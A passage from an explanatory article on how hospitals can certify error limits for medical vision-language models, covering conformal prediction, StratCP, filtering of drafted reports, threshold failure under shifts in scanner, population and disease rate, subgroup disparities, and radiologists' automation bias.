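| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 47.8% | 26.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.6% | 23.2% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 50.7% | 0% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 5.0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accepting half of the answers would save a lot of work, but a 20% limit allows one accepted answer in five to be wrong. The team chose its limits for illustration and doesn't recommend them for patients. At a 5% limit, nothing passed for any model on any set, with or without retraining. More accurate models should do better, since the three best models here had by far the largest certificates.

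AUROC did not predict how many answers a score could certify. On GMAI-MMBench, a trained probe and the mean token entropy had almost the same AUROC (0.627 and 0.625), but the pooled certificate covered 2.1% of answers with the probe and 7.1% with the entropy. AUROC measures the whole ranking, while a certificate depends on the number of errors among the top-ranked answers.

A hospital with labelled cases can use all of them to set the threshold, or use some to train a better score first. Khanmohammadi's team compared the two options by training a probe on half the labels and certifying its threshold on the other half. Splitting the labels this way raised the same probe's pooled certificate from 6.8% to 37.6% with 1,000 SLAKE questions, and from nothing to 11.4% with 2,500 PATH-VQA questions.

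Splitting the labels between training and setting the threshold can be a mistake when the model is strong and labels are few. With 500 SLAKE questions, the probe certified 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers when all the labels were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1% when half were used for training. A hospital with a few hundred cases should probably use them all to set the threshold. With 1,000 or more, it can try both approaches, as long as it chooses between them using separate cases or corrects for having tested two scores.

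Thresholds without a certificate often exceeded the error limit. Across all label budgets and repeated samples, the team also picked the most permissive threshold with an observed error rate of 20% or less. On new questions, error rates exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 tests of these thresholds, compared with 1 of 210 for certified thresholds, where the rate was 20.3%. With a fixed cut-off of 0.8 on two of the probes, which needs no labels, error rates exceeded 20% in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted anything, and the worst was 72.3%.

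### Counting questions, images or patients

The binomial formula assumes the cases are independent, but answers about the same question or image are not independent. If one film is hard to read, a model may get ten questions about it wrong, and those ten errors carry less information than errors on ten different films.

When Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted all five models' answers to a SLAKE question as separate cases, one probe's pooled certificate appeared to cover 26.9% of answers, but it covered 6.0% when they counted each question as one case. The certificate with the larger coverage also exceeded its 20% error limit, with an error rate of 20.9% on new questions, averaged over questions.

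SLAKE has 2,094 questions but only 180 images. A certificate that uses the question as its unit therefore applies to new questions about those same images, but a hospital needs one that applies to new images. With the image as the unit, none of the nine scores certified any answers on SLAKE without medical training. With 1,000 labelled questions, half for training and half for setting the threshold, the retrained probe still certified 30.6% of the pooled answers, down from 37.6%.

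By the same logic, a hospital whose patients often have several films should count each patient once. A simple way to do this is to keep one film and one question per patient in the calibration set. The 600 cases in the sample-size table would then be 600 different patients.

### What a certificate leaves open for one patient

A certified error limit of 5% applies to the average error rate across accepted answers, and the risk is higher than average for a patient whose answer only just passed. In the 600-film example, 4 of the 100 answers with scores between 80% and 90% were wrong, compared with none of the 100 with scores of 95% or above.

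The error rate for some groups of patients can be far above the limit even when the overall rate meets it. If a tenth of the accepted answers concern portable films from intensive care and 30% of those are wrong, an error rate of about 2.2% on the rest still gives an overall rate of 5%. The hospital can certify a separate threshold for intensive care, but this requires a separate calibration set for that group. The certificate is also valid only if future cases resemble the calibration set, so a new scanner can invalidate it for all patients.

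The average also counts all errors equally. On SLAKE, the models were 79.3% accurate on the least consequential types of question and 43.3% on the most consequential. Answers to high-stakes questions made up 14.9% of all answers, but only 5.3% of those that one probe would accept at a 20% error limit. When Khanmohammadi's team gave these questions nine times the weight of the least consequential ones, the best possible coverage for that probe fell from 34.6% to 19.9%. The pattern reversed on GMAI-MMBench because the models were better at diagnosis than at judging image quality. A language model drafted the harm ratings and no clinician checked them, so the figures are rough.

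An accepted answer may not depend on the patient's image. The models clearly used the images in general, since replacing them with black ones turned 60.9% of the models' correct answers into wrong ones. But some GMAI-MMBench answers stayed the same when unrelated everyday photographs replaced the image. Those answers were slightly less accurate than the rest, yet none of the trained probes was less confident in them. A certificate counts such an answer as correct if it happens to match the label, so it can't replace the input checks.

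### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of accepting or withholding a single one. For each calibration case, a program calculates how badly the model's probabilities fit the truth, usually as one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. With 99 calibration films and a 90% target, the program uses the 90th smallest value as the cutoff. If that value is 0.80, the set for a new film includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

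A film with 62% for pneumonia, 27% for collapsed lung tissue and 11% for a tumor would get a set containing pneumonia and collapsed lung tissue. A film with 91% for pneumonia would get a set containing only pneumonia. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* points out that a yes-or-no question has four possible sets: "yes", "no", both and neither.

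If future films resemble the calibration films, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right diagnosis on average. This rate is for patients as a whole, and a particular patient's set may not have a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, a study of spine MRI, notes that the rate may be lower for some groups of patients.

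The 90% applies to all the sets together, so it may not hold for sets with a single diagnosis. Larger sets are more likely to include the true diagnosis, so if a hospital follows the natural rule of accepting single diagnoses and handing off the rest, the misses can be concentrated among the cases it accepts.

### StratCP: separate guarantees for acting and deferring

Jin, Moon and Zitnik, in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, address this problem with StratCP, a method that gives one guarantee for the cases a hospital acts on and another for those it defers. StratCP works with an existing model without retraining, but the model must score a fixed list of outcomes, so the method does not apply to free-text reports.

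StratCP selects the patients whose predictions can be acted on and controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected predictions that are wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration cases and 200 new patients, and 20 of the calibration cases have a wrong prediction with a score above some cut-off. Then about 2% of the new patients, or four people, should also have a wrong prediction above it. If 100 of the new patients score above the cut-off, about 4% of the selected predictions should be wrong, which is within a 5% limit. If only 50 do, the share is about 8% and the cut-off has to be higher.

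The deferred patients are harder cases than average, so a conformal set calibrated on all patients would omit the right diagnosis too often for them. StratCP therefore applies the same selection rule to the calibration cases and uses only those it would have deferred. The clinician receives a set of diagnoses that should include the right one for, say, 95% of deferred patients. StratCP can also use clinical guidelines to group related diagnoses, such as neighboring stages of diabetic eye disease, in a set.

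Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) reports tests of StratCP with two image models, one for retinal photographs and one for stained tissue slides. With 39 possible eye conditions and a 5% error limit, StratCP selected about 119 patients, and 4.8% of the predictions were wrong. Selecting the patients whose conformal set contained a single diagnosis gave about 98, with 4.0% wrong. Among brain tumors predicted to have an IDH mutation, a genetic change that helps to classify gliomas, 4.6% of predictions were wrong with StratCP and 9.6% with standard conformal prediction.

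StratCP also selected glioma patients likely to survive at least 18 months. It was correct for 95.4% of those it selected, compared with 77.7% when using the model's most likely outcome. It selected 37 patients for this task, while standard conformal prediction selected only about two.

Jin and colleagues estimate that finalizing a glioblastoma diagnosis from the stained slide alone could save about 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case. They have not yet tested this in a prospective trial.

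The guarantee is also weaker in one respect than a certified threshold, because a false discovery rate of 5% is an average over repeated use. A particular group of selected patients can have a higher error rate, and the method does not identify which of them have the wrong diagnosis. For deferred patients, a 95% target similarly allows the right diagnosis to be missing from one set in 20.

### Filtering a draft report sentence by sentence

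*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to remove doubtful claims from drafted reports. A language model splits the draft into short claims, and a scoring program rates how well each one fits the image. The filter deletes claims that score at or below a cut-off, and the language model joins the rest back into a report.

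To set the cut-off, the team found the lowest value for each calibration draft that would remove enough claims to bring the draft's errors within a chosen tolerance. Suppose a draft's only wrong claim, "The effusion is larger than before", has a score of 0.4. With zero tolerance, the value for that draft is 0.4, which also removes any correct claims with lower scores. With 400 calibration drafts and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 361st lowest of these values. At least 90% of filtered reports should then be free of wrong claims.

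Li and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays with three report-drafting models, and the filtered reports met the target. They gave each wrong claim one to three penalty points, depending on how clearly it conflicted with the radiologist's report. Unfiltered drafts from MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model and one of the two better ones, had a median of seven points. Getting 90% of its reports to zero meant deleting many claims and sometimes the whole draft. Allowing up to three points cut the share of empty reports by more than half, but that limit lets through a report with one claim that flatly contradicts the radiologist.

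An empty report has no wrong claims, so it counts as a success. If the filter emptied 60 of 100 drafts, ten of the remaining 40 could contain an error and the 90% target would still hold. A clinician who saw only those 40 would then find errors in a quarter of them. The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions, so a report still passes if the filter deletes a correct sentence about a pneumothorax.

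The labels are another weakness. GPT-4o marked a claim as correct only if the original radiologist's report supported it, so a real finding that the radiologist left out counted as an error. The team compared GPT-4o's labels with human raters' labels only on everyday photographs.

The original reports may be less reliable than this approach assumes. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (November 2026), Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues had two radiologists check reports against the images for 97 patients from the database Li's team used. The radiologists judged 30 of the 97 original reports clinically unacceptable and accepted 39.4% of 970 drafts by MedGemma-27B.

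Kontogeorgis and colleagues also compared the radiologists' judgments with automatic measures of report quality. CheXbert, a program that earlier conformal work had used to decide which drafts were acceptable, showed no positive association with those judgments. The best measure, GREEN, had a correlation of 0.70 with them when the team averaged the results for each patient.

The team then tested two conformal methods that show the radiologist several complete drafts and aim to include at least one acceptable draft for 70% of patients. They calibrated both methods on CheXbert's labels and checked them against the radiologists' labels. One method fell slightly short, at 67% to 68%, and showed about five drafts per patient. The other reached 75% to 76%, but only by showing nearly all ten available drafts. Reading five drafts to find one that might be acceptable would probably take longer than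 dictating a report. When the team set a stricter pass mark for CheXbert's labels, neither method could meet the 70% target.

These results come from one model and one database, and the comparison used a single split of the patients. Even so, a hospital that wants to filter drafts should have radiologists label the calibration claims against the images. The radiologists should also record the findings each draft leaves out, so the hospital can set a separate limit on omissions.

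## What new patients, scanners and disease rates do to the threshold

A certified threshold depends on the assumption that future cases resemble the calibration set. The formal name for this assumption is exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the calibration cases in with the new ones, the order would carry no information about which were which. Ordinary changes break this assumption, such as a new scanner, a new clinic or a new kind of question for the model. The error rate above the same threshold can then change, and nobody will know until someone labels new cases.

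### Four kinds of shift

| What changes | Example | Why the old threshold may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disease rate | A screening clinic's threshold moves to an emergency department | More of the "normal" answers are wrong, even if the model reads each film as well as before |
| Patient group | The hospital starts to image more intensive care patients | The model may make more confident errors on these patients |
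| Scanner or protocol | A new detector produces sharper films | Confidence may no longer match accuracy |
| Type of question | "Is there an effusion?" becomes "Has the effusion grown?" | The error rate and the spread of scores can both change |

All four break exchangeability. The assumption can still hold for a varied calibration set if future films have the same mix, for example if a tenth of the films in each group come from intensive care. Even when the assumption fails, the old threshold may still work if the model handles the new scanner's films just as well. The hospital has no guarantee that it will.

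*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested two of these shifts on an image classifier that looks for tumor in tissue slides. The researchers trained it on slides from three clinics and used conformal prediction to return sets of possible answers. The sets contained the right answer as often as the method guarantees on other slides from those clinics, but not on slides from two new clinics. The guarantee also failed on slides from the original clinics when the researchers changed only the proportion of images with tumor.

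### When the disease rate changes

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, so it finds 90% of disease and clears 90% of healthy patients. If π is the disease rate, the share of its "normal" answers that are wrong is:

0.10π ÷ [0.10π + 0.90(1 − π)]

| Disease rate | "Normal" answers that are wrong | "Abnormal" answers that are wrong | All answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
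| 5% | 0.6% | 67.9% | 10% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 20.6% | 10% |

A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see no difference between these two rows. But if it accepts "normal" answers without clinician review and tolerates errors in 1% of them, it exceeds that limit once the disease rate passes 8.3%.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but they may differ between populations. Patients at a referral hospital often have more advanced disease, which is easier to see. Images from patients there who don't have the disease may show scars or the effects of treatment, which can cause false alarms.

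### Glioma patients and healthy volunteers

The brain MRI study by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues shows how much the choice of population can matter. It used slices from 150 glioma patients and another 2,682 slices from 100 healthy volunteers. On the glioma patients' slices, no threshold on stated confidence met a 5% error limit for any of the eight VLMs, and only Gemma-4-12B kept a sizeable share of slices at a 10% limit.

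The results for the volunteers are very different. For them, "no" is always scored as the correct answer to the tumor question, so a model does well just by rarely answering "yes". The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Patients' lesion slices found | Patients' lesion-free slices cleared | Volunteers' slices cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.3% | 61.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.2% | 98.4% | 83.7% |
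| Gemma-4-12B | 61.6% | 70.2% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.0% | 60.1% | 69.0% |

On the healthy volunteers, InternVL2.5-8B would meet a 5% error limit and Qwen2.5-VL-7B a 20% limit without handing off any slices. But they missed 58% and 96% of the patients' lesion slices, respectively. A hospital that validated its handoff rule on healthy people would therefore favor models that miss tumors.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also worked out why stated confidence behaves so differently in the two populations. Let c be the stated confidence and let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A threshold needs right answers to have higher confidence, which makes the covariance of c and z positive. That covariance splits into three terms:

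Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + q Cov(c, z | "yes") + (1 − q) Cov(c, z | "no")

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidence of "yes" and "no" answers, and PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. The first term compares the two answers, and is positive if the one the model gives with more confidence is also right more often. The other two terms measure whether confidence separates right from wrong answers, one among the "yes" answers and the other among the "no" answers.

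For Gemma-4-12B, those last two terms are close to zero, because its average confidence is about 97% for "yes" and 90.5% for "no" whether the answer is right or wrong. The remaining term compares "yes" answers with "no" answers. Among the patients, about 83% of its "yes" answers and 44% of its "no" answers are right, so this term is roughly 0.52 × 0.48 × 0.065 × 0.38, or +0.006. Among the volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so it is roughly 0.475 × 0.525 × 0.065 × (−1), or −0.016. The model is more confident in "yes" than in "no" by the same amount in both groups, but higher confidence tends to go with right answers among the patients and wrong answers among the volunteers.

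The correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the populations for all eight models, although for two of them it was too close to zero for the change to mean much. The team had detailed averages for only four models, some of them pooled over both populations, and called this part of the analysis exploratory. The two sets of scans also differ in ways other than disease. For example, software had removed the skull from the patients' images but not from the volunteers', so a model could tell the sets apart.

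To isolate the effect of the disease rate, the team reweighted the patients' slices while holding each model's sensitivity and specificity fixed. At the original lesion rate of 70%, 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong, and at a rate of 10%, 81% would be. This increase follows from the same arithmetic as the 90% example. The calculation doesn't test what happens when a hospital uses a threshold set on one population for another.

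When a model's confidence mostly depends on which answer it gives, a rule that ignores confidence can sometimes do better. With a 20% error limit on the patients, accepting every "yes" from Gemma-4-12B kept 51.9% of the slices, compared with 48.3% for the best confidence threshold. For MedGemma-4B, the figures were 35.2% and zero. The threshold did better for Qwen3.6-27B, where accepting every "yes" slightly exceeded the error limit but a threshold kept 57.8% of the slices. A hospital can run this comparison in an afternoon once it has labelled cases.

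Lesion size barely affected confidence either. Qwen3.6-27B's detection rate was nearly twice as high for the largest lesions as for the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 95% to 96%. In a clinic that sees smaller lesions, the model would probably miss more of them with almost no drop in confidence.

The study's main weakness is its labels. They come from outlines that annotators drew using several types of scan, so an outlined lesion may not be visible on the single slice the model saw. No radiologist read the individual slices. When the team rechecked four models using only large lesions and lesion-free slices well away from any lesion, all four still had zero coverage at the 5% limit, so that result looks solid. Results at looser limits are more sensitive to the labels. In the same recheck, GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage at the 20% limit rose from 2.5% to 56%. All eight models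 in the study are open, and it tested only their stated confidence, so token probabilities or repeated sampling might hold up better.

### New hospitals, new equipment and new models

Image classifiers show a similar loss when the images come from somewhere new, even when they use better scores than stated confidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026), a rule that deferred about 20% of the retinal photographs in one collection left no missed disease among those it accepted. But one of the scoring methods trained on that collection gave no useful deferral on a second collection. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, temperature scaling cut calibration error to between 0.014 and 0.022 on the development photographs, but the error was 0.086 to 0.149 on photographs from elsewhere.

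A confidence score can remain useful and still leave too many errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* accepted the most confident quarter of a classifier's answers on images of the digestive tract. When the test images were a random sample of the same collection, all the accepted answers were right. When the image resolution differed, 14.8% were wrong. This was much lower than the 31.7% error rate without deferral, but the classifier still missed 39% of the abnormal images in the accepted quarter. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds that the larger the shift, the worse a confidence score ranks the cases compared with a perfect ordering.

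The most direct evidence for VLMs comes from *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested three small models on chest X-rays from two American institutions and one Spanish one, comparing the models' answers on six findings with each institution's labels. After correction for multiple testing, false-alarm rates differed significantly between institutions in 23 of 36 comparisons, and miss rates in 24. The two main models were given the same images but shared only about a third of the significant differences, so a hospital can't use one model's results at a new site to predict how another will behave there.

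The team also asked the model about the findings in two formats, either one at a time with a yes-or-no reply or all together with a narrative reply. They concluded that a hospital has to recheck the model for each format as well as each site. Some of the differences between institutions may come from the labels, because different software extracted them from the radiologists' reports.

A vendor's model update may require a new threshold, as a new scanner can, even if accuracy is unchanged. *Knowing When Not to Predict* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers for diabetic eye disease that were pretrained on unlabelled images. This pretraining improved selective prediction compared with training from scratch. But once accuracy had levelled off, versions saved at different points in the pretraining could still differ markedly in how well they abstained, and longer pretraining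 didn't reliably help.

### Conditions and patients that the average hides

Abstention can go wrong for rare conditions even before any shift occurs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained classifiers to detect 25 conditions in intensive care patients from their records, their chest X-rays or both. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. The main combined model had an AUROC of 0.739 on all patients. When the team let it withhold its most uncertain predictions and averaged the AUROC over all levels of coverage (the share of predictions it kept), the result fell to 0.705. AUROC also fell for the other four models.

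The combined model's overall calibration error was about 2 percentage points, which hid errors of 49 points among patients who had the condition and 9 points among those who didn't. If 5% of patients have a condition and the model gives nearly everyone a low probability, it will be confidently wrong about many of those who have it, and those answers will pass a threshold on uncertainty. Conditions with larger errors of this kind gained less from abstention, or lost more.

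Two features of the measurements may make the result look worse than it is. Splitting calibration error by the true outcome produces a large gap even for a perfectly calibrated model, because one in ten patients with a 10% risk has the disease. The AUROC among accepted cases also becomes unstable when few of them have the condition, even if nearly all the accepted answers are right. A good overall calibration figure is weak evidence of good calibration for any one disease, which is the finding that matters for a hospital. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the combined model's figure from 0.705 to 0.764, but across three designs the gains were small and rarely significant. The data came from one intensive care dataset, and the models were not VLMs.

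*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) reports the same kind of gap in a vision-language classifier that matches skin photographs to disease names. With cut-offs set on one collection and applied to another, an existing conformal method included the right diagnosis for 96.4% of accepted cases overall, but for only 77.0% of those with actinic keratosis, a precancerous growth. The disease with the worst coverage varied with the model and the photographs, and was not necessarily rare in the original collection.

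Abstention can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups of patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets, including one where the task was to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat effusions with chest tubes, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then misses effusions in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

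An invented example shows how a threshold can make this worse.

| | All answers | Wrong | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion without a tube | 100 | 50 (50%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 90 (10%) | 600 | 12 (2%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 660 | 48 (7.3%) |

The threshold halves the overall error rate, so the hospital would probably consider it a success. But the error rate rises among untreated effusions, because the classifier is confident that there is no effusion when the image shows no chest tube.

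On the real X-rays, accuracy for the worst-off group sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the model abstained more. It never rose by much except at low coverage, where the estimates were noisy. In a dataset of hair color in photographs, the worst-off group's accuracy fell steadily. Even where every group gained, the groups already doing well gained more. On a text dataset, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Training the models to do equally well on every group before any abstention largely fixed this, but it requires group labels for the training data.

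Later medical work suggests that some gaps arise simply because scores run higher in some groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared racial groups within two hospitals using 117 chest X-ray classifiers. None of the classifiers showed a significant difference in AUROC, so they ranked films about equally well in each group. At a shared threshold, however, false-alarm rates differed significantly for 107 classifiers in one hospital, with a median gap of 12 per 100 films without the finding, and for 54 in the other, with a median gap of 6. A hospital could in principle correct for the higher scores by moving the threshold, but no threshold can fix the tube problem if the wrong answers are the confident ones.

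*Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021) compared several uncertainty measures with similar overall performance. It found that as the model rejected more cases, the gaps between racial groups and between scanners depended on which measure it used.

### Setting the threshold again

The safest response to any shift is to label new local cases and reset the threshold, because this requires no assumption about what changed. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the guarantee with 1,000 images from the new clinics. Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that the same applies to a VLM after a change of scanner, case mix or question style.

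Labelling takes time as well as money. A certificate at a 5% limit may need 600 labelled films, which would take a department six working weeks at 20 a day. Until then, the department has to send every case to a clinician or run the model without a guarantee. New labels also don't improve a poor score. If no threshold passes at the new site, the model shouldn't answer there.

A hospital could use a smaller labelled sample to spot a serious problem, but not to set a limit on errors. Yu and colleagues used 25 to 200 labelled answers at a new institution to estimate how often each type of answer was right. Simple estimates worked better than a procedure that chose among seven methods using data from the other institutions. But the 95% intervals from one of the best methods contained the actual result only 87% of the time, and less often at the hardest institution.

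### Reweighting the old cases

Weighted conformal prediction tries to save labels by giving more weight to the old calibration cases that look like the new ones. The weight of a case with image x is:

w(x) = (how common x is at the new site) ÷ (how common x is in the calibration set)

Suppose 540 of 600 calibration films come from ordinary wards and 60 from intensive care, while a new site takes half of its films in intensive care. Each ward film gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each intensive care film gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The effective sample size, a measure that *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) uses to check whether such weights are reliable, is:

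n_eff = (Σw)² ÷ Σw² ≈ 216

So the 600 films are worth about 216, because the result now depends heavily on 60 of them.

When the weights are unknown, they have to be estimated. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026), which measures volumes in 3D scans, trains a classifier to tell new cases from calibration cases. With equal numbers of each, a calibration case that the classifier rates 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The method needs only unlabelled images from the new site.

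*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the method. The first is that every kind of image at the new site also occurs in the calibration set. If a new scanner's films look so different that the classifier can always identify them, the old films get weights near zero and reweighting no longer works. The second is that the same image implies the same chance of disease in both places. A higher disease rate breaks this assumption, since a faint patch is more likely to be pneumonia where pneumonia is common.

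When the disease rate changes, a hospital can instead weight the calibration cases by diagnosis, as Mehrtens and colleagues suggest. If the rate rises from 5% to 30%, each calibration case with the disease gets a weight of 6 and each healthy one gets 0.74. The hospital must know the new rate, and the disease must look the same in the new patients as in the calibration cases, which it may not if the new patients are sicker.

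Errors in the weights also weaken the guarantee. The guaranteed coverage in *In-Context Graphical Inference*, a non-medical paper, drops by the average relative error in the weights, so a 10% error turns a 90% guarantee into 80%. Even with perfect weights, the usual guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows how to get a guarantee for a hospital's actual calibration set by aiming at a stricter level, but this also assumes known weights.

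### Detecting unfamiliar cases

No method can promise a low error rate on every case after an arbitrary shift. As *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains, a guarantee must either assume something about the shift or let the system withhold some answers. A shift detector withholds answers by handing off images that look unlike the reference set. The one in Akhtar and Tanveer's system measures how unusual a new photograph is and defers the case if few familiar photographs are as unusual.

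A detector that flags unusual images can't replace the confidence threshold, because unusual images aren't always harder to read than familiar-looking ones. In a study of fetal ultrasound, *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), models trained to recognize the scanner were better at detecting altered images. But when their uncertainty was used to choose which cases to withhold, accuracy on the main task, naming the anatomical view, was generally lower than when the uncertainty came from a model trained on that task.

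Detectors that look at one image at a time also miss changes in disease rate, because each film still looks ordinary. The share of "abnormal" answers is a better signal. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, this share rises from 14% to 34% when the disease rate goes from 5% to 30%. A hospital can even work backwards:

disease rate = (share of "abnormal" answers − 0.10) ÷ 0.80

Using the share of "yes" answers to detect a change in disease rate fails for weak models. At the rates measured on the glioma patients, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would answer "yes" on 1.6% of slices if none had a lesion and on 4.2% if all did, so even an extreme change would be hard to see. A new scanner that causes false alarms would also look like a rise in disease. A shift in the share of "yes" answers is a reason for the hospital to label some cases as part of monitoring after launch.

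### Separate thresholds for separate groups

If scores run higher in one group than another, separate thresholds can correct the difference without retraining. Akhtar and Tanveer did this by disease. They used validation cases to find the diagnoses that the conformal sets tended to omit, then set a more generous cut-off for those diagnoses on other cases. Coverage of actinic keratosis rose from 77.0% to 97.0%. Their formal guarantee covers only cases like the calibration set, so the results on the new collections are encouraging but carry no guarantee. More generous cut-offs can also produce sets that list nearly every disease, which don't help the clinician.

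The main obstacle to setting a separate threshold for each patient group is that each group needs its own calibration set. Dividing patients by race, sex and age at once soon leaves groups too small to certify. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds, but they describe earlier work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in missed disease by setting a threshold for each X-ray view. This approach is practical because the scanner normally records the view and the hospital doesn't need to know the patient's race.

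The hospital also has to decide which error rates to make equal across patient groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* points out that when disease rates differ, an imperfect classifier can't give two groups the same miss rate, the same false-alarm rate and the same share of wrong positive answers. Even with identical sensitivity and specificity, "normal" answers are wrong more often in the group with more disease. In the 90% example, 0.6% of them are wrong in a group with a disease rate of 5%, and 4.5% in a group with a rate of 30%.

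A group can't have its own threshold if nobody knows who belongs to it when the model answers. For example, identifying patients with an effusion and no chest tube requires the diagnosis that the model is supposed to provide. But the hospital can see which films have no tube and set a separate limit on missed effusions for those films.

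## How clinicians use the answers the model gives

Even a certified threshold lets some wrong answers through. In hospitals that use report-drafting tools, a radiologist checks each draft before signing it. How much this check justifies loosening the threshold depends on how many of the model's mistakes the radiologist would catch. Several experiments suggest that clinicians catch fewer of these mistakes after seeing the model's answer than they would by reading the image alone.

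Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on a wrong answer from the model, for example by signing a draft report that calls collapsed lung tissue pneumonia. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the model didn't report it, for example a pneumothorax that the draft doesn't mention.

### Following a wrong suggestion

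In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded correctly 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

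These figures compare mammograms that came with right suggestions to mammograms that came with wrong ones. The right suggestions probably helped, so the gap overstates the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion.

Trainees can be just as easy to mislead about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. For every case, some residents saw a sound estimate and others a wrong one. The residents then chose between options such as biopsy and routine screening.

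| Readers | Right answers when the AI was right | Right answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents' accuracy fell most on the cancer cases. When the AI underestimated the cancer risk, they chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when its estimate was accurate.

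The advanced residents may have held firm because the errors were easy to spot. The wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the advanced residents rated their confidence in the wrong ones at a median of 1 out of 5. Experienced readers are less reliable when the error is small. Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane led an experiment that moved 30% of an AI program's grades by one category. The most experienced radiologists still followed 30.0% of the altered grades they saw before making their own decision, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

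Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without a commercial program that had raised false alarms on half of the scans. Three of the radiologists were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. Without the program, the residents were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 readings of the falsely marked spots. With it, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program.

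The program also helped the residents, who found every aneurysm with it and only 69% without it. A hospital might accept some extra MRIs in exchange. But some of the pressure to order them was legal, since two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted it.

A clinician's agreement with the model is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents gave their reasons for revising their readings after seeing an AI result. When they changed the grade, their reasons were mixed, and sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgment. A high sign-off rate may therefore mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers have stopped questioning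 them.

### Trusting silence

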